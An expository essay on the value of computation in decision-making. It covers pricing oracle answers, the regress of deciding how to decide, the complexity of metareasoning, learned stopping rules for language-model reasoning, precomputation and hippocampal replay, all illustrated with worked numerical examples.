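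Halpern and Pass also prove a result about zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The listener could have generated everything it sees in such a proof by itself, with some extra computing. They show that if the listener already knows the claim is true and knows how its own programs behave, the conversation is worth no more to it than a suitably faster computer. An agent can therefore limit what it pays for some kinds of help to what it would pay for the extra speed.

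### The value of running a calculation

Older research studies the value of doing a calculation oneself. In 1952 Good distinguished type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the cost of reasoning, from type II rationality, which takes that cost into account. Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) reports that Matheson applied a similar idea to a bidding problem in 1968, asking what further analysis of the bid would be worth. The paper defines the net value of a computation as the resulting increase in the utility of the agent's decision, minus the cost of the computation.

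The haulier can estimate this increase before she opens the logbook. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that, after reading it, she will put the probability of an open pass at 80%, and a 30% chance that she will put it at 40%. If she has to choose now, she should use the weighted average, which is 68%. The pass then has an expected utility of 680, so she should take the coast road, which has an expected utility of 700.

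If she works through the logbook first, 70% of the time she will take the pass for an expected £800, and 30% of the time she will stay with the coast for £700. Her average is £770. The calculation raises the expected value of her decision by £70, and since it takes an hour worth £60, its net value is £10.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, call the £70 the expected value of perfect computation. If φ is the probability the agent would reach by completing the calculation, and φ̄ is its present average estimate of φ, this value is

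Σ_φ P(φ) · max_D u(D, φ) − max_D u(D, φ̄)

where u(D, φ) is the expected utility of decision D when the probability is φ. It has the same form as the value of perfect information, with the result of the calculation in place of the true state. Horvitz and colleagues write it as an integral, since φ can take any value from 0 to 1.

Their own example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator quickly. If she isn't, the ventilator may lengthen her stay and expose her to pneumonia. The doctors should use it if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. A computer can work out that probability from a network of medical facts, but if she is in failure, each minute of calculation makes treatment less effective.

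Horvitz and colleagues tested a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability and then narrows them. On a network of 37 medical variables, the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, further calculation has no value because it cannot change the treatment. With sample estimates of the utilities, they found that this could happen well before the calculation reached a final probability. They describe these results as preliminary, and had studied only updates on single pieces of evidence.

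Horvitz and colleagues also cite Russell and Wefald, who applied the value of computation to game-playing programs in 1988. A program choosing a move can always examine one more position, but doing so helps only if it might change the program's choice.

Applying that test to each step separately would be a mistake. Suppose an agent with the $1,000 bet receives a random number below 2⁴⁰ and tries dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on. It starts out more than 96% sure that the number is composite, and finding a divisor would confirm this. Each failure to find one makes the number more likely to be prime, but that probability stays below half until the agent has tried every prime up to about 1,800. No early division can change the agent's answer on its own, but a few hundred together can. The agent therefore has to value the whole series, much as the buyer of the safe's digits does.

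The value of computation and the value of computational information are closely related, though Halpern and Pass note that their concept isn't quite the same as Horvitz's. Suppose someone sells the haulier an index that cuts her hour with the logbook to ten minutes, and the cost of the calculation from £60 to £10. The calculation's net value rises from £10 to £60, so the index is worth £50 to her, even though it adds no information about the pass.

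### The highest price for a reliable answer

An oracle that sells the answer itself saves her the whole calculation. To find the most an agent should pay for this, let V₀ be the expected utility of the best act it could choose now, and V* its expected utility if it acts on the correct answer. Let c be the cost of calculating that answer and p the oracle's price. If utility is linear in money, the agent has three options:

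1. It can act now and get V₀.
2. It can calculate first and get V* − c.
3. It can buy the answer and get V* − p.

Buying is at least as good as acting now if p is no more than V* − V₀. It is at least as good as calculating if p is no more than c. The highest price worth paying is therefore

min(c, V* − V₀)

In words, this is the smaller of the cost of calculating the answer and the gain from having it.

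Doing the calculation herself would cost the haulier £60, and knowing the answer would gain her £70, so she should pay up to £60 for it. The man's price of £50 is good even if he has only read her logbook. If the lorry has to leave in ten minutes, she can't do the calculation and should pay up to £70. Once she has worked through the logbook herself, his answer is worth nothing to her.

In the $1,000 primality bet, an agent that considers both answers equally likely should pass if it has to act now, so V₀ is 1. Knowing the correct answer makes V* equal to 1,000, a gain of 999. If calculating the answer costs $300, the oracle's answer is worth $300. If the agent can't calculate it, the oracle's answer is worth $999.

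An agent that already leans towards one answer has less to gain, because it can guess. If it is confident enough to guess and has probability r of being right, guessing has an expected utility of 1,000(2r − 1), and learning the correct answer adds 2,000(1 − r).

| Confidence that the number is composite | Best utility without calculating | Highest price if calculation is out of reach | Highest price if calculation costs $300 |
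|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (pass) | $999 | $300 |
| 80% | 600 (guess) | $400 | $300 |
| 85% | 700 (guess) | $300 | $300 |
| 95% | 900 (guess) | $100 | $100 |

The answer to a difficult question can be worth little if not much depends on it. When the agent is more than 85% confident, it shouldn't do the $300 calculation, so the calculation's cost no longer affects what it should pay for the answer. An agent that knows how rare primes are should pay only about $75 to learn whether a random number below 2⁴⁰ is prime, however hard the number is to test. In the game where a correct answer wins $2 and giving up earns $1, no player should pay more than $1 for the answer.

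The formula assumes that the oracle is reliable and answers at once, and that the agent must either complete its calculation or not start it. If the agent can calculate partially, the most it should pay for an answer may be lower. Suppose the haulier can skim the logbook at a cost of £10 and has a 50% chance of learning what the whole book would show. If skimming fails, she learns nothing but can still spend the hour on the full calculation. Skimming first gives her an average of £730, compared with £710 if she goes straight to the full calculation. If the man won't wait while she skims, she should pay him at most £40, so his price of £50 is too high. If he will wait, she should skim first and pay him only if skimming doesn't give her the answer.

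In general, the highest price is V* minus the expected utility of the agent's best option without the oracle. That option may be a rough estimate, a time-limited search, or a cheaper adviser.

### Whether beliefs about impossible states can be rational

All of these prices depend on probabilities that an ideal reasoner would never have. One objection is that such probabilities expose the agent to certain loss. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that 1,000,003 is prime and sells a ticket for £60 that pays £100 if it is. The agent expects to make £10, but since the number is prime, it is certain to lose £40. Many decision theorists see being willing to accept such bets as a sign that someone's probabilities are irrational.

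But the buyer of the ticket has to know that the number is prime to exploit the agent. Someone who had seen the barrier on the pass could take the haulier's money in the same way, and nobody would call the haulier irrational for not knowing about the snow. The comparison isn't perfect, because the haulier couldn't have learned about the barrier from her logbook, while the agent could have tested the number. But if the test would have cost more than the agent could lose on the bet, risking the loss was better than paying to avoid it. An agent that knows others may have done the calculation should also be wary of anyone eager to bet.

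A harder objection is that too few rules remain. In Halpern and Pass's model, each state makes a number either prime or composite, so the two probabilities still add to 1. But the model allows an agent to be 90% sure that 91 is prime just after working out that 7 × 13 = 91. Hacking's condition helps here, since it assigns zero probability to anything the agent knows to be false. But it doesn't settle which consequences the agent ought to have noticed, and a haulier who failed to notice that 800 is more than 700 would still satisfy it.

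The value of computation suggests that an agent can reasonably leave a consequence undrawn if working it out would cost more than the expected gain. Comparing 800 with 700 takes almost no effort and tells the haulier which road to take, so she has no excuse for not doing it. Computing a remote digit of π would usually cost her more than she could gain from knowing it.

Frequencies can also show that some of these beliefs are better than others. About one in 27 of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ is prime. If an agent gives each randomly drawn number a 1 in 27 chance of being prime, its confidence will match the share of primes over many draws, even though each number is necessarily prime or necessarily not. The agent can do better by also checking whether the number is odd, then roughly doubling that chance for odd numbers and ruling out even numbers above 2.

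Describing uncertainty about a calculation as uncertainty about what a machine will show makes it seem less strange, but it still involves impossible states. Horvitz and colleagues do something like this when they define φ as the probability their program would report if it had time to finish. Being unsure what a screen will show sounds like ordinary uncertainty about the world. But the program and its input already determine the result, so a correctly working machine could not show anything else.

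Beliefs of this kind can therefore be a reasonable use of limited means, even though they violate Savage's postulates. It is less clear where an agent should get the probabilities. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their agent must be willing to assign probabilities to events such as a program halting within 10,000 steps, and that working these out also takes computation. They suggest an agent could start with a range of probabilities, narrow it over time, and choose the act with the best worst-case expected utility.

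That approach can change the price a great deal. In the $1,000 bet, an agent that is 90% sure the number is composite, and can't calculate, should pay up to $200 for the answer. If it knows only that the probability is between 10% and 90%, it should pass under the worst-case rule, and it would then pay up to $999 for the answer.

In their 2014 paper, Halpern and Pass also point out that they don't count the agent's effort in working out which algorithm is best. They consider this appropriate for agents with enough experience of the available algorithms, from trying or analysing them. The haulier has used her logbook for years, so she has a good idea of how long checking it takes and how often it changes her mind. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem would have to estimate both before knowing what to offer the oracle.

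## The cost of working out whether to buy

To value the man's answer, the haulier had to estimate how likely the logbook was to change her mind, which also takes time. Suppose the lorry leaves too soon for her to use the logbook, and the answer is worth £70 to her on half of such mornings and £30 on the other half. The man always charges £50. If she buys every time, she breaks even on average. If she first spends six minutes, at £1 a minute, working out which kind of morning it is, she buys only the £70 answers and gains an average of £4 a morning after counting her time.

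She doesn't know that those six minutes are well spent until she has done this sum. If the sum takes her five minutes, she ends up £1 worse off than if she had never considered the offer. She could first work out whether the sum is worth doing, but that takes time too, and so does deciding whether to work that out.

### Lipman's fixed point

Economists often explain poor choices by supposing that thinking takes effort and that people use the best procedure they can, given that effort. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, points out that this looks inconsistent, because it assumes that people who can't find the best act can still find the best procedure.

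In his example, an agent can take either $100 or an amount f(1), which might be $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has the definition of f in front of it but doesn't know the value. Lipman builds up a description of its problem in stages:

1. The agent has two acts, and is unsure what f(1) is.
2. It can also try to compute f(1) or approximate it, so these procedures join its list of options. It may be unsure how long they would take, or whether its calculator can handle the number.
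3. It can reduce that uncertainty too, for example by buying a book of algorithms. These options join the list and bring more uncertainty with them.

Lipman proves that this process reaches a fixed point, where the list contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty and the uncertainty covers everything on the list. His proof requires a limit, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one calculation.

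An infinite sequence of stages 1, 2, 3 and so on is not generally enough. A procedure that does a calculation from the first stage, then one from the second, and so on without end belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore adds further stages after all the finite ones, using the transfinite numbers of set theory.

He argues that at the fixed point the agent must simply choose the option it perceives to be best, since nothing else could explain its choice. This removes the inconsistency and partly answers Savage, who had asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. An economist can consistently describe an agent as both limited and choosing the best option it can see.

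The proof doesn't help the haulier at the depot, though, because it shows that a suitable description exists without showing how to construct one. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. If she wrongly suspects that the man's answers are worthless and turns him down, she still fits the model. Lipman says explicitly that the modeller, not the agent, goes through the stages. He also notes that no procedure on the final list can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

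Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that such a description has much to do with the problems real agents face. Each further level of deliberation takes more effort to think through, and the benefits soon shrink. Lipman could reply that his agent never has to think through the levels. That seems fair if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants advice.

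Other ways of setting up the regress give less promising results. Thorstad reports that Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, found a solution only for agents whose procedure leads to the same act in every state of the world. Such a procedure ignores all evidence, so it would rarely be rational.

### How hard it is to choose calculations well

If the haulier ignores the higher levels and asks only which calculations to do, the problem is one that computer scientists call metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even simple versions of it can be very hard.

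In one of their examples, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. It has default routes, which a computer can improve if it spends long enough on a city. The company knows exactly how much each amount of computing time would save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it can save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city instead.

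In general, let fᵢ(n) be the saving from n steps of computing on problem i. Given N steps in total and a target K, the question is whether some division of the steps satisfies

Σᵢ nᵢ ≤ N and Σᵢ fᵢ(nᵢ) ≥ K

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed division, but finding one is as hard as solving a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. The family includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit.

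Uncertainty about the results makes the problem harder. Conitzer and Sandholm also consider a robot that can test several sites for metal before digging at one of them. Deciding which site to test first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if the robot can test each site only once and every site is worth −1, 0 or 1.

Another robot has reached a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0, but the wrong manoeuvre destroys the robot. It therefore has to be certain what the gap is before it tries to cross. It has three tests:

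| Test | If yes, the gap may be | If no, the gap may be |
|---|---|---|
| Am I inside a building? | Staircase | Any of the three |
| Do I hear a dropped object land? | Staircase or hole | Hole or canyon |
| Can I walk around the gap? | Staircase or hole | Any of the three |

When both answers are possible, each is equally likely. If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside, because no other test can determine the best decision alone. This gives an expected utility of 1/3. If it has time for two tests, it should start by dropping an object. If it hears the object land, it should then check whether it is inside. If it doesn't, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests gives at most 1/3.

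With many states and tests, this kind of planning is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this their most significant result.

These proofs concern the worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't mean them as an argument against metareasoning. The newspaper's problem becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before. The proofs also assume an agent with a fixed amount of time to spend, so they don't cover one that pays for each calculation, like the haulier.

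*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that deciding optimally when to plan and when to act takes at most polynomially longer than solving the planning problem itself. But the proof relies on running the planner to the end and recording every step, so an agent that used this method would solve the problem before deciding whether it was worth solving.

### Looking one step ahead

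The usual shortcut is to estimate the net value of each calculation as if it were the last, and to stop calculating when no estimate is positive. Lin's planners do this at every step, so an agent that acts now can still calculate later.

The shortcut fails when calculations are useful only together, like the early divisions in the primality bet. Suppose someone offers £10 for correctly saying whether the sum of two digits far along in π is odd or even. Computing each digit costs £1, and the agent considers each digit equally likely to be odd or even.

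| What the agent does | Chance of winning | Average after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | £5 |
| Computes one digit, then guesses | 50% | £4 |
| Computes both digits | 100% | £8 |

Knowing one digit doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd, so the one-step value of computing either digit is −£1. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore guess, which gives up £3 on average. Repeating the estimate would give the same result, because nothing has changed.

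The mistake also makes the agent willing to pay an oracle too much. If it thinks it can make at most £5 alone, it will pay up to £5 for the answer. It should pay no more than £2, because it could make £8 alone.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a more realistic case. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard costs 20, so she should evacuate if the probability of serious damage is above 5%. The probability starts at 10%. In the paper's model, one simulation that predicts no serious damage lowers it to exactly 5%, which leaves her indifferent, and one that predicts damage raises it, so she still evacuates. A single simulation is therefore worth nothing. Two favourable simulations lower the probability to about 3.3%, and not evacuating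 then has the lower expected cost. Before she runs them, the two simulations together are worth about 0.29 per city.

One-step estimates are optimal when each calculation improves the decision by less than the one before. An agent can therefore rely on them if it has some reason to expect diminishing returns, but the π bet shows how badly it can do if that expectation is wrong.

### Learned rules and fixed budgets

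Callaway and colleagues tried to correct the one-step estimate with a program that learns. If more calculation never makes the decision worse on average, the benefit of continuing to calculate lies between the benefit of one more step and the value of perfect information. The program estimates that benefit as a weighted mixture of these quantities, minus a multiple of the cost of calculating. It finds good weights by trying different ones on practice problems.

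In one experiment, the program had to choose among two to five options. It could sample an option to see whether it paid off, at a cost of between 0.0001 and 0.1 per sample, and take up to 24 samples before choosing. The scores are the average reward of the chosen option, minus the cost of sampling:

| Rule for when to stop | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Learned rule | 0.654 |
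| One step ahead | 0.60 |
| Always sample as much as possible | 0.20 |

Controlling computation clearly helped here, and even the one-step rule was far better than sampling to the limit. But the scores don't account for learning the rule, which took thousands of practice problems.

A fixed budget is simpler. The agent decides in advance how long to calculate, then acts on what it has found. In the π bet, an agent with a budget of £2 would compute both digits without considering whether the first was worth computing. The agent still has to choose the budget, and one that suits a £10 prize is too large for a £2 prize.

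The philosopher Jon Elster proposed a similar answer to the regress, in which the agent stops at some level and accepts a choice that is good enough. Thorstad objects that the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at its options, and that it could deliberate about both.

The agent can also combine a budget with a rule for allocating it. In the tornado example, the manager has 24 hours on one supercomputer, and Callaway and colleagues compared their learned rule with dividing the simulations evenly among 10 or 30 cities. The rule took a few milliseconds to pick the next city, while a simulation took from 15 minutes to 16 hours. The comparison assumed a much slower 3.6 seconds per pick. Even so, the manager lost time for at most one simulation by using the rule, and it led to better evacuation decisions. The scenario is hypothetical and the comparison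 again excludes training, but it suggests that control is likely to be worthwhile when the calculations take a long time, choosing among them takes little, and the same kind of problem comes up often.

### Teaching a language model when to stop

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability the model gave the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. Each model wrote four pieces of reasoning per question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above average for that question. They did this for five rounds, with questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

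For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, an existing method that keeps reasoning of any length if it leads to the correct answer. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Charged for length | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
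| Llama-3.1-8B | Charged for length | 63.5% | 146 |

The models wrote 23% and 32% less. The margins of error on accuracy overlap, so the safest reading is that writing less did no harm. A model could write less by being brief on every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions it could already answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. All the models wrote less on the easy questions, but the difference was larger after the new training, up to about 50% for the smaller model.

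These were small models from 2024, and the size of the saving may not carry over to later ones. The method also requires correct answers to the training questions. It scores reasoning after the fact, whereas an agent deciding whether to think has to estimate the benefit beforehand. In effect, training takes a one-time effort to obtain many known answers and produces a rule that needs little computation to apply to later questions.

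### Leaving the optimising to the designer

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in 1995, called bounded optimality. Instead of asking whether an agent chooses each calculation optimally, they ask which program does best on the machine it has and the problems it will face. For a machine M and a class of problems E, it is the program l that maximises

V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running l on M over those problems, including the effects of the time it takes. The designer looks for this program, and the agent only runs it.

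For example, suppose the π bet offers £10 half the time and £2 the other half, and that reading the size of the prize costs 10p. A program that always guesses averages £3, and one that always computes both digits averages £4. A program that reads the prize, computes for £10 and guesses for £2 averages £4.40. The best of these programs therefore includes some metareasoning, which earns more than it costs. A program that also paid to work out whether to read the prize would do worse, since reading it is always the right choice on these problems.

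This ends the regress for the agent, because its program can be the best one even if it never considers whether to deliberate. The designer, however, has to search among programs, which takes time, and has to decide how long to search. Conitzer and Sandholm's results apply here too, because a program that always chose its calculations optimally would have to solve the problems they studied or already contain the solutions.

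Callaway and colleagues faced this difficulty in their experiments on planning. They calculated the best possible rule for small problems, but didn't attempt it for larger ones because it would have taken well over six hours. They had to judge that the result wasn't worth the time without first calculating its value.

Handing the problem to a designer still helps, because the designer can spread the cost over many decisions. In the opening example, the haulier gained £4 a morning by working out which mornings justified the £50. If discovering this policy took £40 worth of her time, she would lose £36 by using it for one morning, but would break even after ten. The designer may also have a faster machine or more time than the agent, and can test programs instead of reasoning about them.

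Thorstad's own solution to the remaining problem is to judge acts, ways of deliberating, and ways of choosing how to deliberate separately, each by whether it is the best available at its own level. At some level, the best option may be not to deliberate further, because doing so would take more effort than it is worth. A designer who stops there has done the right thing, even if no one has calculated that stopping was right.

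That seems correct as an account of what makes stopping rational, but it doesn't tell the designer when to stop. A limit on the stakes can help. If the haulier buys an answer worth £30 for £50, she loses £20, and if she refuses one worth £70 at that price, she misses out on £20. Thinking about this morning's offer therefore can't save her more than £20, however many levels she considers. At £1 a minute, she should never spend more than twenty minutes on it.

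## Calculating before the problem arrives

Precomputation means working out a decision before the situation that calls for it arises. A designer who works out a rule in advance can spread the cost over many decisions. Precomputation can also be worthwhile for a single decision, because an hour of work may cost less beforehand. An hour with the logbook costs the haulier £60 on a working morning but only £12 on a Sunday evening, when she has nothing as profitable to do. If Monday may be frosty, she could look up past frosty mornings on Sunday evening.

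The risk is that Monday turns out mild and she has spent her evening on a question nobody asks.

### When early work pays

Let p be the chance that the problem arises, n the number of times the agent will then use the answer, s the cost that each use saves at the moment of need, and k the cost of computing and storing the answer now. The agent pays k for certain and expects to save s on each of p · n uses. The gain from precomputing is therefore

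p · n · s − k

Suppose a calculation costs 2 if done now and 10 if done later, and there is a 30% chance of needing it once. The expected gain from doing it now is 0.3 × 1 × 10 − 2 = 1. At a 20% chance, the expected saving is 2, so the gain is zero. The haulier's £12 and £60 are in the same ratio, so she should open the logbook on Sunday if the chance of frost is above 20%.

| Chance of need | Uses | Cost now | Cost later | Gain |
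|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 10 | 10 | −7 |
| 30% | 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

When a calculation is equally burdensome before and after a problem arises, an agent can never gain by precomputing the answer for a single use. It might as well wait to see whether the problem arises. Precomputing can help only if the calculation is less burdensome beforehand or the agent expects to use the answer more than once.

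Like the highest price worth paying an oracle, the saving s can't exceed the improvement that the answer brings to the decision. If the answer would improve the decision by only 6, an unprepared agent would skip the calculation that costs 10. Precomputing then saves 6 instead of 10, so it loses 0.2 on average. But if the agent would have no time to calculate when the problem arrived, s is the whole improvement, which may be far more than 10.

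### Dividing idle time among possible problems

The formula covers one problem at a time, but an agent with a free hour usually has several it could prepare for and must choose how much time to give each. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, asks how a computer that is idle between tasks should divide that time among the problems it might face next.

In his simplest version, an answer is useless until it is complete, and the aim is to keep the expected wait as short as possible once the next problem arrives. Problem i has probability pᵢ and takes time tᵢ to solve. If the agent has already spent time xᵢ on it, the expected wait is

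Σᵢ pᵢ (tᵢ − xᵢ)

Each minute spent on problem i shortens the expected wait by pᵢ minutes, however long the problem takes to solve. The agent should therefore solve the most likely problem first, then the next most likely, and so on.

For example, suppose problem A has a 50% chance of coming next and takes 60 minutes, B has a 30% chance and takes 10, and C has a 20% chance and takes 5. Spending a free half hour on A shortens the expected wait by 15 minutes, even though A is still only half done. Finishing B and C first and giving the remaining 15 minutes to A shortens it by 11.5.

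The agent needs only a ranking of the probabilities to follow this policy, and it doesn't have to know how long the idle time will last. But it must be able to save unfinished work. If it lost everything it hadn't completed, half an hour on A would achieve nothing, and it would do better to finish B and C.

Some delays also cost more than others. If a minute's wait on problem i costs cᵢ, the agent should rank the problems by pᵢ · cᵢ. An emergency with a 5% chance and a cost of £20 a minute comes before a routine request with a 50% chance and a cost of £1 a minute. This ranking works only if the cost grows steadily with the delay. If the harm comes all at once after four minutes, the agent has to search for a good way to divide its time.

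### When part of an answer is useful

Many methods give a rough answer quickly and then refine it. For these methods, Horvitz defines flux as the rate at which computing in advance raises the agent's expected utility. It equals the probability that the problem arises multiplied by the rate at which computing improves the answer.

If each problem's rate is constant, the agent should again finish the problem with the highest rate before starting another. With diminishing returns, it should always work on whichever problem currently has the highest rate. The table gives an example with two problems.

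| Problem | Chance | Improvement per minute, first 10 minutes | Improvement per minute, next 10 | Expected gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | £3 | 50p | £1.80, then 30p |
| B | 40% | £2 | £1 | 80p, then 40p |

With twenty minutes free, the agent should spend ten on A and ten on B, for an expected gain of £26, compared with £21 for spending all twenty on A. When partial answers have value, it can therefore be better to leave the likelier problem unfinished.

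Moving between problems may have a cost, such as that of loading different data. Horvitz shows that when the rates are constant, moving is worthwhile only if the expected remaining idle time is longer than that cost divided by the difference between the rates. If leaving A for B costs £2 and B yields 50p a minute more, the move recovers its cost after four minutes.

When returns increase instead, working on the problem with the highest current rate of return can fail. The first minutes on a problem may look worthless even though completing the calculation is valuable, as with the two digits of π. The best choice then depends on how long the idle time is likely to last.

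The agent may also be able to keep refining its answer after the problem arrives. Suppose each minute of delay then costs £1. An unprepared agent would calculate until another minute improved the answer by less than £1, and then act. Early work up to that point replaces work the agent would have done anyway, so each minute saves £1 of delay if the problem arises. Early work beyond that point improves the answer further, but by less than £1 a minute. In both cases, the value of a minute of early work is the chance that the problem arises times either the cost of a minute's delay or the improvement that minute makes to the answer, whichever is smaller.

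All these policies need some estimate of which problems are likely to come next. A medical diagnosis program already has one, because it must estimate the probability of each test result to calculate the value of the information a test would provide. While the doctor carries out the test, the program can use the same probabilities to decide which results to prepare for. Most programs don't already have such estimates, and Horvitz expects progress to depend mainly on finding efficient ways to forecast future problems.

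A rough forecast can be enough if early work takes almost nothing away from other tasks. Horvitz used 95,000 moves between pages on the MSNBC news site to estimate which page a reader would open next, then tested the estimates on 6,000 other moves. A browser that fetched the fifteen likeliest pages in advance would have had the next page ready about half the time. At least fourteen of the fifteen would have gone unused at each step, so fetching them makes sense only on a connection that would otherwise be idle.

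### Which decisions to store as ready-made rules

An agent that computes an answer in advance for every situation it might face doesn't need to calculate when one arises. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 1989) compares such an agent with one that calculates each time.

Their example is deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. There are m findings, each present or absent, and each has a weight that measures how strongly it points towards or away from the disease. If the findings are independent given whether the patient has the disease, the weights add up, and the doctor should treat when the total passes a threshold. A program can add the weights when the patient arrives, or the designer can choose n of the findings, work out the best decision for every combination of them, and store the decisions in a table.

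Heckerman and colleagues value each design over its whole working life:

r × (expected value of its decisions − expected cost of delay) − cost of memory

Here r converts the value for one patient into the value for all the patients the system will see. The terms resemble those of the precomputation formula, with one added because a table usually leaves out some of the findings and so may give worse decisions than a calculation.

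The table leaves out some findings because each additional finding doubles its size. Ten findings need 1,024 entries and twenty need more than a million, while a program that adds weights only has to store a few numbers per finding. Heckerman and colleagues suggest adding findings one at a time, choosing whichever raises the table's net value most, and stopping when none raises it. Like other rules that look one step ahead, this one can stop too early, so they recommend looking a few steps further before giving up. The designer then compares the finished table with the calculating program.

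A tree can take less space than a table. In one of their examples, the doctor checks one finding and treats at once if it is present. If it is absent, she checks a second. She withholds treatment if the second is also absent, but if it is present, she checks a third to decide whether to treat. The tree holds four decisions, whereas a table of the same three findings would hold eight.

How much the findings left out of the table matter depends on how the evidence is distributed. When a few findings were strong, a table covering about 16 findings lost less than 1% of the value of full calculation. Such a table would need 65,536 entries, which is easy to store. When most findings were weak, keeping the loss to 1% took about 50 findings and a table of 2⁵⁰ bits, or roughly 140 terabytes. The patterns of evidence were invented, so these figures show how steeply the table's size can grow, but not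 which pattern is typical of medicine.

Ready-made rules also suit people who have to decide quickly. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams*, a follow-up to this work, derives simple rules from a large decision model for human teams to follow under time pressure. One motive is that many people think it unwise to leave life-and-death decisions to machines. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that designers can also prepare rules for how long to think, for cases where working that out on the spot would use up the benefit.

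### Gain times need

Animals may do something similar when they rest. A rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. While the rat sits still, these cells often fire again in the order of a route through its surroundings, but much faster than the rat could run it. Neuroscientists call this replay.

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, treat each replayed step as a small calculation that updates the animal's estimate of what an action is worth. They ask which update would most improve its later behaviour, and show that the value of updating an action at place s is

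gain(s) × need(s)

The gain is how much better the animal will choose at s after the update:

gain(s) = Σₐ [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] · Q_new(s, a)

where π is the probability of choosing action a at s, before or after the update, and Q_new is the updated estimate of the long-run reward from that action. The need is the number of times the animal can expect to be at s, with later visits counting for less:

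need(s) = Σᵢ γⁱ · P(the animal is at s after i steps)

where i runs from 0 and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Suppose an update shows that turning left at a junction is worth 2 and turning right is worth 5, and so raises the rat's chance of turning right from 30% to 80%. The gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If the need is 2, the update is worth 3. An update at another junction with a gain of 10 but a need of only 0.1 is worth 1, so the rat should do it later. An update that leaves the rat's choices unchanged has no gain, however often the rat passes the junction.

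Need corresponds to p · n in the precomputation formula, and gain corresponds to s, although gain measures better choices instead of saved calculation. The cost k acts as a threshold. In the theory, as *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) describes it, updates continue until none is worth more than the time it takes.

Mattar and Daw use the two factors to explain why replay runs in different directions. When a rat is about to set off, the need is greatest for places just ahead, which favours replaying the route forwards. When it has just found food, the gain is greatest at the place it came from, and then at the place before that, so replay should run backwards. They simulated an agent that made its updates in order of value, and the resulting sequences qualitatively resembled recordings of place cells.

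Experiments give the theory some support. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that replay just before a run towards a reward, or just after arrival, favoured the animal's current route. Replay focused on the task also predicted how accurately the animal would choose later. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more beneficial.

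After people had learned the result of a choice, however, Wimmer and colleagues found more replay of paths those people had recently visited less often, which they interpret as a way of preserving memories. Seldom-taken paths would usually have a low need, so gain times need doesn't obviously explain this finding. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* compares recordings from rats in a maze with a network that learns when to stop and plan, and finds a striking resemblance. In that model, replay helps with the decision the animal is making now, so a resemblance between simulated and recorded sequences can't establish that the brain is calculating in advance. Some human studies also rely on brain scans that are too slow to show a rapid sequence directly, as *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* acknowledges of its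 own scans.

The theory also does not explain how an animal could find the best update. To know an update's gain exactly, the animal would need the new estimate, which is what the update produces. Mattar and Daw say they identify which memories would be best to use in principle, not how the brain might find them efficiently.

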